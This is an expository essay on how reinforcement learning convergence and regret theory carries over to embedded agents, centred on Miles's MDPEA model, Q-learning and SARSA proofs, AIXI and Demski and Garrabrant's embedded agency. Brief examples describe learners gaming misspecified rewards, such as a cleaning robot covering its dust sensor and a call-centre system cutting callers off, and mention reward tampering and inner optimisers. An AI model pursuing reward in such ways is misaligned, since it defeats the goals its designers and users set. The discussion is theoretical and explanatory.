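# Embedded agents and reinforcement learning theory: what can be reconciled and what is lost

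## What reinforcement learning theory assumes about the agent

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. An agent (a program, a robot, a trading system) takes actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Theorems in the field show that particular learners eventually act as well as possible, or lose only a little reward while learning.

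Nearly all of those theorems place the agent outside the world it acts on. The agent sends actions to the world, and the world affects the agent only through the observations and rewards it returns. Such an agent is called a *dualistic agent*. A household robot does not fit this model well, because it can fall down the stairs, its owner can unplug it, and other machines can learn its habits. An *embedded agent* is part of its environment and subject to the same dynamics. How much of the theory carries over to embedded agents depends on exactly what each proof requires.

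### States, actions and rewards

The usual model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. For a warehouse robot, the state might include the robot's position, load and battery charge. At each step the agent sees the state, acts and receives a reward, and the process moves to a new state according to $P$. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history or the agent's reasons for acting.

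A *policy*, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The *learning rule* is the procedure that changes the policy as experience comes in. Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, points out that neither belongs to the MDP. The dualism arises because the MDP's states describe a world that does not include the policy or the learning rule.

Rewards may keep arriving forever, so their plain sum may be infinite. Discounting deals with that: a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent, and if every reward lies between 0 and 1, no stream of rewards can be worth more than $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The *action-value* of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards is the expected discounted sum

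$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big].$$

The *value* of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the same sum, except that the policy also picks the first action. We write $Q^*$ for the action-values of the best policy. An agent that knows $Q^*$ can act optimally by taking the action with the highest action-value in each state.

Often the agent cannot see the whole state. A *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, adds a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. For example, the warehouse robot's camera might show only one aisle, and several aisles might look alike. A good policy then has to use the history of observations and actions, because the latest image alone does not show where the robot is. Miles concludes that an engineer can discard the learning algorithm in an MDP once it has produced a good policy, but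 in a POMDP the algorithm has to keep running to process the history.

Values grade a policy. To grade a learner, whose policy changes as it goes, theorists often use *regret*, the reward that the learner loses compared with the best policy in a stated comparison class $\Pi$:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big],$$

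where the second expectation runs over the learner's own behaviour. Some regret is the price of finding things out. The usual goal is *sublinear* regret, which grows more slowly than $T$. If it grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the learner has lost about 100 after 10,000 steps and about 1,000 after a million, so the loss per step falls from a hundredth to a thousandth. A learner that loses a tenth of a point on every step forever has linear regret, and its average never catches up.

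### Why the best values are unique

The optimal action-values satisfy the *Bellman optimality equation*:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \max_{b} Q^*(s',b).$$

An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The unknown $Q^*$ appears on both sides, so it is not obvious that the equation has exactly one solution.

Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the standard proof, which treats the right-hand side as an operation on tables. A table holds one guess for each state-action pair, and computing the right-hand side for every entry produces a new table. For two different starting tables, $D$ is the largest gap between matching entries. The rewards are the same in both calculations, so they cancel when one new table is subtracted from the other. In any next state, the two starting tables' values for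 their best actions differ by at most $D$. Averaging over next states cannot raise this difference above $D$, and the result is then multiplied by $\gamma$, so the largest gap between the new tables is at most $\gamma D$.

Two different solutions therefore cannot exist. An update leaves a solution unchanged, so the gap $D$ between two solutions would have to satisfy $D \le \gamma D$, and with $\gamma$ below 1 that forces $D = 0$. The Banach fixed-point theorem shows that a solution does exist and that repeated updates from any starting table converge to it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, a table of zeros is wrong by at most 10. After 44 updates the error is below 0.1, since $10 \times 0.9^{44} \approx 0.097$.

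The cancellation step makes the large assumption that the same $R$ and the same $P$ apply to both tables. If the environment instead responded to the policy a table recommends, as a rival or a good predictor might, different probabilities would apply to the two tables, and nothing would guarantee that the gap shrinks.

The discount factor makes the errors shrink here, but they can also shrink without it. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, study an agent that maximises the probability of ever reaching a target, without discounting. They measure the error in each state relative to $T_s$, the longest expected time under any policy before the process ends. Each update multiplies this relative error by at most $1 - 1/\max_s T_s$, so a longest expected time of ten steps gives the same bound as $\gamma = 0.9$. The result requires assuming that the agent can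 never stay in some region forever without the process ending. If such a region existed, the longest expected time would be infinite, the factor would reach 1 and the errors would no longer be guaranteed to shrink.

### Learning the values from experience

A Bellman update requires $P$ and $R$, and a learner does not have them. *Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, makes do with one experience at a time. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and landing in $s'$, the learner changes a single entry of its table:

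$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\big].$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the step size. If the entry is 4, the reward is 1, the best entry in the next state is 5, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, then the bracket equals 5.5, and the entry moves a tenth of the way there, to 4.15.

*SARSA*, short for state, action, reward, state, action, differs in one term. It uses the action $a'$ that the agent really takes next, whether or not that action looks best:

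$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\big].$$

If the agent in the example explores and picks an action whose entry is 2, the bracket comes to 2.8 and the entry being updated falls to 3.88.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the Q-learning table converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 under these conditions:

- Rewards are bounded, and the transition probabilities and mean rewards are fixed functions of the state and action.
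- The table holds a separate entry for every state-action pair.
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each pair, the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.

The last item is the *Robbins–Monro condition*. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that an entry can move any distance from a bad first guess, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the randomness of single experiences dies out. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both requirements. A constant step of 0.1 fails the second because its squares add up to infinity. Steps of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on fail the first because they add up to only about 1.64, so the entry may never fully recover from a bad first guess. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025), which writes the convergence argument as formal proof code, allows any step sizes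 that meet the condition when the samples are independent.

Watkins and Dayan's proof uses a card game that shows why the probabilities have to stay fixed. Each card records one experience, and the newest card is on top of the stack. To take action $a$ in state $s$, the player searches downward for a card with that state and action, then flips a coin whose chance of heads is that card's step size. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards below it. On tails, the player keeps searching. The current Q-table is exactly optimal for this game. As the stack grows, the game's probabilities approach those of the real process, because every card for a given state and action is a draw from the same distribution. If the robot's wheels never stopped wearing down, the stack would mix draws from many slightly different distributions, so there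 would be no single process for the game to approach.

Q-learning's guarantee holds for any exploration method that keeps visiting every state-action pair. SARSA needs a stricter condition, because its table reflects what the agent actually does, including random exploration. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) proved in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that SARSA reaches the optimal values and policy if, in addition to the other conditions, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often but, in the limit, chooses the action with the highest entry in the table. Exploring with probability $c/n$ on the $n$th visit to a state, for some $c$ below 1, achieves this.

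They also give a three-state example in which exploration changes which action is best. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and no exploration, going right from one of the states is worth 75.8 and going left 74.9. If the agent explores half the time, going right leads to a state where it will sometimes take a bad action by accident, so going left is worth more, 58.8 to 58.6. SARSA's learned values include this effect of exploration, but Q-learning's do not. So even in a tiny MDP, the best action can depend on a fact about the agent.

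None of these convergence results bounds how much reward the agent loses while it learns. Chang and Bansal stress that if an agent forever takes random actions a fixed fraction of the time, its table converges to the optimal values but its behaviour remains suboptimal. If those random actions lose a constant amount of reward on average, the agent's regret grows linearly with time.

### Bayesian learners and AIXI

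A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses about the environment and a prior probability for each, and updates the probabilities as evidence arrives. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is among those hypotheses, with a prior above zero. Game theorists call this a "grain of truth".

Prediction can work without realizability. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* that a Bayesian predictor's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis $h$ in its set by at most $\log(1/\pi(h))$, where $\pi(h)$ here means the prior probability of $h$. This bound holds even if every hypothesis in the set is false. For a hypothesis with a prior of 1/1024, it is ten bits over all time. But without realizability, the learner's probabilities may oscillate forever or be badly calibrated, and its estimates of hidden quantities and causes may be wrong. An agent that plans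 its actions using such estimates has no similar guarantee.

*AIXI*, due to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the Bayesian learner taken to its ideal limit. Its hypotheses are all the programs that a universal computer $U$ can run, and at step $k$ it chooses

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

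Here $o$ stands for observations, $r$ for rewards, and $m$ for the last step. A program $q$ of length $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so ten extra bits make a hypothesis 1,024 times less likely. The innermost sum includes only the programs that reproduce everything observed so far, and the alternating sums and maxima cover every possible future up to the final step. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability. One result, that AIXI gets the most expected reward if the environment really is drawn from its prior, is close to a restatement of the definition. Another applies only to a modified version that randomises. AIXI is also uncomputable, although every environment it considers is computable. It is therefore missing from its own hypotheses, which becomes a serious problem when the world contains other agents like it.

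### Agents inside the world

Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI as their model of a dualistic agent. An embedded agent, in their account, lacks well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as its surroundings. They object that AIXI explains rational action only by making the agent far bigger than the world it has to learn about. This objection has little to do with running time, since they are willing to learn from models that nobody could run.

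They divide the resulting problems into four areas, which they say are closely entangled. *Decision theory* concerns what it means to choose the best action when the choice is itself a fact about the environment, which may also contain copies or predictors of the agent. *Embedded world-models* must fit inside an agent much smaller than the world, so they cannot include the true environment in full detail. *Robust delegation* is the problem of building a more capable successor, or becoming one through self-improvement, without losing the original goals. *Subsystem alignment* is the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from working against the whole, since some of them may turn into optimisers with goals of their own.

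### The seven conditions

Miles approaches the same gap from an engineering perspective and lists seven conditions under which reinforcement learning is "fully applicable", meaning that simulations are accurate and convergence proofs are valid. (Miles then builds a model that embeds the agent only partly, so existing algorithms still run on it.) The list is a good checklist, but some of its conditions are stronger than the theorems require.

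Watkins and Dayan's proof that Q-learning converges requires bounded rewards whose mean depends only on the state and action. It does not require the reward channel to be incorruptible or the rewards to measure what the designer had in mind. If covering a dust sensor earns a cleaning robot a high reward, and the state records that the sensor is covered, the theorem still holds, and Q-learning will converge to covering the sensor and leaving the floor dirty.

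The theory only partly assumes that sensors and actuators are fixed. Watkins and Dayan remark that their result extends to action sets that differ from state to state, so the proof still holds for a robot that loses an arm, provided the state it observes includes whether it has the arm. Miles accepts that such encodings are possible but finds them unnatural, because picking up a hammer becomes a jump to another region of the state space, where actions that used to do nothing start to work. If the state leaves out the condition of the hardware, the same action in the same apparent state has different effects at different times, and the convergence theorem no longer applies. If the hardware eventually stops changing, however, the theorem applies again from the last change onward, because it allows any starting table.

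The same reasoning covers a single erasure of the agent's memory, but not interference that never ends or a change to the learning rule itself, such as a step size stuck at zero. Miles's condition on the learning algorithm also rules out observation by other agents, and here the proof does need the exclusion. Ding describes single-agent theory as the study of environments with fixed dynamics that do not respond strategically to the learner. If the dynamics are not fixed in this way, the cancellation in the Bellman proof fails.

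An MDP can easily represent death as a state that the agent never leaves. The Bellman equation keeps its unique solution, and a planner that knew the probabilities would correctly avoid death. But learning breaks down, because a dead agent cannot keep trying every action in every state. Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every state is reachable from every other. Watkins and Dayan instead allow episodes that don't follow on from one another, so an experimenter can put the agent back wherever more data is needed. This is easy in a simulator but much harder with a real robot. Miles notes that most robot training takes place in simulation for this reason, and that it leads to unexpected failures later when the simulation was wrong.

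Restarts also allow convergence despite a *trap*, a situation that permanently lowers the reward the agent can obtain. But a single uninterrupted run has no restarts, so one mistake that lowers reward by a tenth of a point per step forever is enough to make regret grow linearly. Miles presents sublinear regret as the common way to specify how much permanent loss is tolerable.

As for the agent's size, Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may not converge properly with anything other than a look-up table. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contains a convergence theorem for Q-learning with linear approximation, but only for finite sets of states and actions. Miles says the agent must be able to model the environment extensively, which is more than Q-learning requires. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a Q-table has 10,000 entries,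 while a full table of transition probabilities has 10 million.

| Condition, after Miles | Where the theory uses it | Everyday violation | What needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing can destroy the agent | Infinitely many visits to every state-action pair, in Watkins and Dayan's theorem | A delivery robot rolls into a canal | The mathematics, unless someone can restart the agent |
| Its actuators stay the same | Fixed transition probabilities for each action | A gripper wears smooth and starts to drop parcels | Common practice if the state records the wear; otherwise the mathematics |
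| Its sensors stay the same | The agent sees the true state at every step | Frost covers a car's camera | Common practice if the agent can still identify the state; otherwise the mathematics |
| Other agents can neither change nor observe its learning algorithm and parameters | One fixed set of probabilities for all tables in the Bellman proof; one update rule throughout | A rival shop works out how a pricing program learns and exploits it | The mathematics, apart from one-off changes to the table |
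| Its parameters suffice to model the environment extensively | The look-up table in Q-learning; realizability for Bayesian learners | A chess program has no room for a value for every position | The mathematics, though Q-learning needs only the values and no full model |
| Its reward channel is incorruptible, invisible and well specified | Only bounded rewards with a mean that the state and action fix | A call-centre system that earns reward for short calls learns to cut callers off | Common practice, unless corruption makes the rewards drift in ways the state does not record |
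| No single action permanently locks out more than a small amount of utility | Sublinear regret; the assumption of Singh and colleagues that every state is reachable from every other | An office assistant program deletes the only copy of an archive | The mathematics, for regret in a single run; convergence with restarts does not need it |

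## A decision process that contains its agents

Miles's *Markov decision process with embedded agents* (MDPEA) lies between the dualistic agent and the fully embedded one. It keeps the structure of the MDP but places the agent's policy and learning rule in the world, which can change them. Other parts of the agent stay outside. A model that divides the agent in this way is a *partial embedding*. The MDPEA is an unusually clear case because Miles explains why he embedded the policy and the learning rule but nothing more.

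Miles could have started with a world that has no built-in agents, such as a cellular automaton or a particle simulation, which contains only matter following rules. Some researchers try to recover agents from such worlds. The 1984 game *Core War* also comes close to full embedding. Two players each write a program, and both programs run on one virtual machine until one hijacks the other. But *Core War* only ever has one goal, so its programs have little to learn, and a particle simulation has no rewards or actions for Q-learning to use. Miles writes that he stopped short of full embedding "to keep it partially compatible with existing learning algorithms and analysis techniques".

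### Brains, sensors and actions

An agent in this model consists of a *brain*, a set of actions and a set of sensors. Reinforcement learning usually specifies less about the agent. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the field has a canonical mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, but none of an agent. Q-learning, for example, is one procedure an agent might run, not a general model of agents.

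In one of Miles's examples, a team of robots cleans a house while its owner, a tinkerer, keeps adding and removing the robots' parts.

| Part | What it is | In the tinkerer's house |
|---|---|---|
| States, $S$ | Configurations of the world, leaving out the agents themselves | Dirt on the floor, coffee in the pot, positions of robots and books |
| Actions, $A$ | Everything that any agent could do; each agent has its own subset | Sweep, make coffee, swap books |
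| Perceptions, $P$ | The readings that sensors can return | A distance, a yes or no, a book title |
| Sensors, $Se$ | Functions from the state, the rewards and the agents to a perception | Distance from the wall; whether the pot is full |
| Brains, $Br$ | Functions from a reward, perceptions and available actions to an action and a new brain | Q-learning with its current table |
| Transition function, $T$ | A rule giving the next state and the next agents | Sweeping cleans the floor; the tinkerer swaps parts |
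| Reward function, $R$ | A rule giving each agent a number | +4 for a full pot, −5 for scattered books |
| Discount factor, $\gamma$ | The weight on later rewards, as in an MDP | The same for all the robots |

The brain and the transition function carry most of the novelty. If $Ag$ is the set of all possible agents, a star marks a list of any length, and $2^X$ is the set of all subsets of $X$, then

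$$br : \mathbb{R} \times 2^{P} \times 2^{A} \to A \times Br, \qquad T : S \times Ag^{*} \times A^{*} \to S \times Ag^{*}, \qquad Ag = Br \times 2^{A} \times 2^{Se}.$$

A brain returns an action and its own replacement. Learning consists of this replacement. After a Q-learning update, for example, the new brain is the old one with one table entry changed. The transition function receives a list of agents and returns another list. It can delete an agent by leaving it out, create one by adding it, or alter one by returning it with a missing sensor, an extra action or an erased memory. The transition function of an ordinary MDP cannot delete, create or alter agents, because it receives only a state and an action.

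Time advances in ticks of a single clock. One tick in the tinkerer's house might go like this:

1. Every sensor computes its reading from the current state, the agents and the latest rewards. The vacuum cleaner's distance sensor returns half a metre.
2. Each brain receives its own latest reward, its readings and its list of actions. The vacuum cleaner's brain updates its Q-table and picks "sweep".
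3. The reward function gives each robot a number, which the robots will receive on the next tick.
4. The transition function computes the next state and the next list of agents. The floor gets cleaner, and the tinkerer, who is part of the transition function, removes the vacuum cleaner's distance sensor.

On the next tick, the vacuum cleaner's brain gets one fewer reading. The order of the steps also affects learning, because a brain updates itself before the world acts on it. If the tinkerer wipes the vacuum cleaner's memory in step 4, the wipe also erases the update from step 2.

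The model has the compatibility that Miles wanted. Any standard algorithm can serve as a brain, since a brain receives rewards and observations and returns actions. The model can also reproduce an ordinary MDP, using one agent, a sensor that reports the whole state, and a transition function that always returns the agent unchanged. Watkins and Dayan's theorem then applies under its usual conditions. If the transition function changes the agent, the algorithm still runs, but the theorem may no longer apply. The thesis offers a model, test environments and a learning algorithm, but no new convergence theorem for this case. The next section covers the experiments with the algorithm.

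### The closed chain

A *Markov chain* is a process whose next state depends only on its present state and chance. An MDP is not a Markov chain by itself, because its actions must come from outside the model. An MDPEA needs no input, because the model includes the brains that supply the actions and describes how those brains change.

Miles presents this as a major advantage. He argues that a fixed policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain, but if a learning algorithm keeps updating the policy, nobody can predict the next policy from the previous step. The whole system is then not Markovian, and the mathematical tools for Markov chains do not apply. Putting the brain into the model makes the system Markovian, so the tools apply again.

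His claim about the MDPEA holds after a small fix. The current state and agents do not fully determine what happens next, because brains and sensors also use the rewards from the previous tick. Adding those rewards to the description gives a Markov chain.

His contrast with ordinary MDPs is much weaker. Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Constant Stepsize Q-learning*, agree that the sequence of Q-tables is not a Markov chain by itself, because the next table depends on where the agent is. But the latest transition and the Q-table together form a Markov chain. With a fixed exploration policy and a constant step size, even the chain's transition probabilities stay the same over time. Researchers had also used such tools on learners before the thesis. *A Distributional Analysis of Sampling-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) proves that when Q-learning updates all its entries at once with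 a constant step size, the distribution of its table converges to a single long-run distribution.

More complicated learners need a longer description. If the step size shrinks, the description can include a clock. *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* (2025) treats a learner with adaptive step sizes by tracking how often it has visited each state-action pair, and the resulting chain's rules change over time. If the policy depends on the Q-table, as it does for most practical learners, the table is already part of the description, so the future still depends only on the present.

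So the Markov property does not require an MDPEA. The model adds a new way for the world to affect the learner. In ordinary Q-learning, the world affects the table only through rewards and next states, which pass through the update rule. In an MDPEA, the transition function can read the table directly and write any values into it.

### Stationary distributions and mixing times

The main use of a Markov chain is to predict long-run behaviour. Suppose a working robot breaks on any given day with probability 10 per cent, and a broken one gets repaired with probability 50 per cent. In the long run the robot works on five days out of six, whatever its condition today. These proportions are the chain's *stationary distribution*. If the probabilities of the robot working and being broken match them on one day, they also match them on the next. A robot that earns 6 on each working day therefore earns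 5 a day on average.

The *mixing time* is the time the chain takes to get close to the stationary distribution from the worst starting point. A broken robot has a 50 per cent chance of working after one day and 70 per cent after two. The long-run figure is about 83 per cent, so the gap is 33 points after one day and 13 after two. With the common threshold of 25 points, the mixing time is two days.

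For a learner, the stationary distribution can describe the Q-table itself. Zhang and Xie show that with a small enough constant step size $\alpha$, the table keeps fluctuating, and its long-run average differs from $Q^*$ by approximately $\alpha B$, where $B$ does not depend on the step size. Averages from two step sizes can be combined to cancel this error. If the true value is 5 and $B$ is 2, a step size of 0.1 gives an average of about 5.2, and 0.2 gives about 5.4. Doubling the first average and subtracting the second gives 5, apart from smaller errors.

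Mixing times are also useful in learning theory. *Switching Theory for Q-Learning* (2026) bounds the error of Q-learning in a single unbroken run. The noise term in the bound has order $t_{\text{mix}}\sqrt{\alpha} + \alpha\, t_{\text{mix}}$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $t_{\text{mix}}$ is the mixing time of the states and actions under a fixed exploration policy. If the mixing time doubles, the step size must fall to about a quarter of its value to keep the leading term the same.

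*Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) analyses a harder case, in which the learner follows its own changing table and tries apparently inferior actions less and less often, so the mixing time can grow without limit. The paper still proves a regret bound of nearly $N^{9/10}$ over $N$ steps for one exploration scheme. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that bound is about 250,000 after a million steps, compared with about 1,000 for methods that favour unfamiliar actions.

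That regret bound does not follow from chain theory alone. The proof also assumes that the averaged update has the same fixed point, $Q^*$, whatever the current table and exploration schedule. Without this assumption, the proof could show that the learner settles down, but not that it settles near the optimum. The assumption can fail in an MDPEA, as can the Bellman proof, because the transition function can depend on the table. The chain might still have a stationary distribution, but the agent is not guaranteed to behave well under it.

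Even the stationary distribution may not be unique. The standard uniqueness theorem requires the chain to be *irreducible*, meaning that it can eventually get from any configuration to any other. Convergence from every starting point also requires that the chain not move in a fixed cycle. Ordinary Q-learning has a similar requirement. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (Nanda and Chen, 2025) assumes only that some policy makes the chain of environment states irreducible, even if the learner never uses that policy, and shows that this assumption is necessary for convergence.

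Miles wanted to model permanent changes to agents, which easily violate irreducibility. Suppose robots A and B compete for the only charging dock, and whichever runs out of power first shuts down for good. The chain ends up in states where only A is running or states where only B is, and it can't move from one set to the other. Each outcome has its own stationary distribution, and any mixture of the two distributions is also stationary. One can still calculate the probability of each outcome from a given starting state, but the long-run distribution can now depend on that state.

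### Too many configurations to list

The chain also gets very large once it contains the learner's memory. A robot on a grid of 25 cells with 4 actions has a Q-table of 100 entries. If each entry takes 16 bits, the table takes 1,600 bits and has $2^{1600}$ possible values, a number with 482 digits. The chain has 25 times as many configurations, one for each combination of table and cell, and adding a sensor or a second agent would increase the number further. With a fixed policy, the same robot would give a chain of 25 configurations and a matrix of 625 transition probabilities.

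*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses the same construction to restore the Markov property for an agent that learns during deployment. For an agent with $n$ adjustable 16-bit values, it splits each state into one new state per memory setting. The paper counts $16^n$ settings, but the correct number is $2^{16n}$. For the 100 entries on the grid, this gives $2^{1600}$ rather than $2^{400}$. The paper adds that many of the extra states may never matter, because no possible history leads to most memory contents.

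The *spectral methods* that Miles hoped to use calculate how fast a chain mixes from the eigenvalues of its transition matrix, but nobody could write down a matrix with $2^{1600}$ rows. *Markov Chains and Mixing Times* (Levin, Peres and Wilmer, 2009), which he cites for these methods, aims to determine convergence rates from the size and geometry of the state space, and a large chain with a helpful geometry can mix quickly. For example, a deck of 52 cards has about $8 \times 10^{67}$ possible orders, yet seven riffle shuffles mix it well. That result depends on the regularity of shuffling, which a chain of robots rewriting their own memories does not generally have.

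Zhang and Xie avoid listing tables by showing that two coupled copies of the learner grow closer. But their theorem requires a very small step size. On the 25-cell grid, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and equally frequent visits to all 100 state-action pairs, the step size must be below about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ times an unspecified constant. The argument also relies on errors shrinking as they do in the Bellman proof, and a transition function that rewrites the table can undo that shrinking.

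One can always simulate the chain of an MDPEA, but this just means running the agents and recording what happens, as in any other learning experiment.

### Nothing left to choose

A deeper problem with a closed chain is that it leaves no action to choose, which a faster computer would not change. In an MDP the action is a free variable, so for each state we can compare what would follow from each action and pick the best. In an MDPEA, the initial state and agents already determine the probability of every later action. We can use the chain to calculate that the vacuum cleaner will sweep with probability 0.7, but not to evaluate whether sweeping would be better than waiting.

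Demski and Garrabrant describe the same difficulty for embedded agents in general. To optimise usually means to find the input that gives a function its highest value, but an embedded agent has no such function. It has a world that contains it, and in that world it takes only one action. Conditional probability does not always help, either. The probability of a clean floor given that the robot sweeps is

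$$P(\text{clean} \mid \text{sweep}) = \frac{P(\text{clean and sweep})}{P(\text{sweep})},$$

and if the robot's brain never sweeps in this situation, the fraction is $0/0$.

An MDPEA includes every agent's brain, so no agent is left to choose. One way to restore the choice is to leave a single agent out of the chain. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) starts with an environment for $k$ agents and fixes the policies of some of them, which makes those agents part of the environment for the rest. If all but one of the policies are fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. However, that agent is dualistic again, because the environment receives its actions but has no access to its policy.

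Alternatively, the designer can choose the brain with the highest value, where a brain's value is the expected discounted reward of the agent that starts with it. The chain determines these values. But the optimisation happens outside the world, and the Bellman equation, which compares actions one state at a time, does not in general solve it. The best brain sometimes takes an action that looks inferior when actions are compared on their own.

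### Parfit's Hitchhiker

*Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a dilemma from decision theory, is such a case. A hitchhiker is dying of thirst in the desert. A driver stops, looks at her and judges, with 98 per cent accuracy, whether she will pay him once they reach the city. He takes her there only if he expects payment, and he can't force her to pay. In Miles's version, survival is worth a million to her and the payment costs her 20.

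An MDPEA can represent the driver's judgement as a sensor. Sensors take the full list of agents as input, so this one can compute from the hitchhiker's brain whether the hitchhiker will pay, and return the right answer with probability 0.98. Miles simplifies the story to a single step in which both people act simultaneously.

| Hitchhiker's brain | Reward if he drives her | Reward if he leaves her | Chance of a ride | Expected reward |
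|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | 999,980 | 0 | 98% | About 979,980 |
| Does not pay | 1,000,000 | 0 | 2% | 20,000 |

If we hold the driver's action fixed, paying never helps. She loses 20 if he drives her and gains nothing if he leaves her. But a brain that leads her to pay does almost fifty times as well as one that doesn't, because the driver's action depends on which brain she has. Paying is better as long as the driver's accuracy is above about 50.0005 per cent.

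Miles argues that a POMDP can't represent the dilemma because the agents are not part of it, so the driver would have nothing to judge. A designer could add a contract that forces the hitchhiker to pay, but then she would no longer be free to refuse. Miles is right that the ordinary formalism can't represent a prediction of the policy itself. Newcomb's problem, the best-known case of this kind, has an environment that responds to the agent's policy.

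He also says the one-step version loses no information, which is less convincing. In the original story, the hitchhiker decides whether to pay after she is safe, when paying can no longer help her. Brains in an MDPEA can replace themselves at every tick, so the brain that reaches the city may not be the one the driver inspected. A two-step version would need a sensor that predicts what her brain will turn into. The one-step version also gives her nothing to learn from, and Miles accepts that Q-learning does not apply to it. His model represents the dilemma and makes the better brain easy to see, but it gives the hitchhiker no method for finding it.

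### Sensors that read each other

Sensors can inspect agents, and agents include sensors, so an environment can be circular. In an example from Miles, two agents have one sensor each, and each sensor returns whatever the other returns. He lists this among environments that are mathematically impossible or nonsensical.

The example as stated does not determine what the agents perceive. If the readings are $x$ and $y$, the definitions require $x = y$ and $y = x$, which any shared value satisfies. The definitions become contradictory if each reading is 0 or 1 and the second sensor returns the opposite of the first, because no pair of readings satisfies both $x = y$ and $y = 1 - x$. A computer that tried to run either version would call one sensor, then the other, then the first again, and never finish the tick.

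The circularity also limits which sensors the model can contain. Every set of sensors belongs to some agent, so there are more agents than sensors. If there are at least two perceptions, there are more functions from agents to perceptions than there are agents. $Se$ therefore can't include all of these functions.

An MDP does not have this problem because its calculations run in one direction, from state to action to next state. Miles does not want to avoid the problem by forbidding mutual inspection. He notes that two people playing rock-paper-scissors each think about what the other is thinking without trouble. He expects such situations to become more common when digital agents can read each other's code.

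His proposed solution is to limit the resources of brains and sensors. A sensor that can do only a limited amount of computation has to stop and return something, which ends the circle. He cites a 2016 result by Andrew Critch that agents with limited resources can still prove useful facts about each other's code, so he expects the model to lose little from the bound. The thesis does not develop the idea, though. In the contradictory example, the bound makes every reading well defined, but what the agent perceives then depends on an arbitrary limit. If a sensor with a budget of $d$ calls the other sensor with a budget of $d-1$, and a sensor with no budget left returns 0, then the first sensor returns 1 for a budget of 2 or 3, 0 for a budget of 4 or 5, and 1 again for 6 or 7.

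### What remains outside the world

The tinkerer's house also shows the limits of the embedding. Suppose a rock hits a robot's camera and ruins part of the picture. In an MDPEA, a sensor is an indivisible function, so nothing can damage it. The transition function can only replace the good camera with a worse one from a set of broken cameras defined in advance. The robot's brain then treats the worse camera as a new device, even though most of the picture is unchanged.

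Miles lists several more limits of this kind. In the model, sensors work instantly and without side effects, so an ultrasonic sensor can't double as a transmitter. Actions are indivisible, and technically brains are too, because the model doesn't describe their internal parts. The transition function can replace one brain with another, but if the tinkerer cut a brain in half, the modeller would have to decide in advance which two new agents should result.

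Rewards come from outside the universe, through a channel that nothing can alter. An agent may ignore its reward or pursue a goal stored in its own brain, but it can't tamper with the source of the rewards, because that source isn't anywhere it can reach. Similarly, if a robot copies itself, a line in the transition function creates the copy, and the robot can neither inspect nor change that line. It generally can't assemble another robot from smaller pieces and switch it on unless the modeller has written that possibility into the rules.

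Miles concedes that a theorem guaranteeing an agent's behaviour in a model this abstract would not guarantee its behaviour once deployed, where a physical robot depends on its atoms and a program on its machine code. He suggests building brains and sensors on top of a virtual machine, as in *Core War*, so that an agent becomes a region of code that other code can damage. Researchers could analyse algorithms in a simpler model and compile them to machine code for closer study. They would still have to choose the machine, and Miles warns that a more detailed model could easily become impossible to analyse or lose compatibility with existing methods. He had left part of the agent outside to preserve that compatibility.

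## Learning when the environment can change the learner

In Miles's model, a standard algorithm's convergence theorem may no longer apply, or the theorem may apply and the algorithm still behave badly. The outcome depends on whether the environment changes the learner's exploration rate, memory, actions or reward function.

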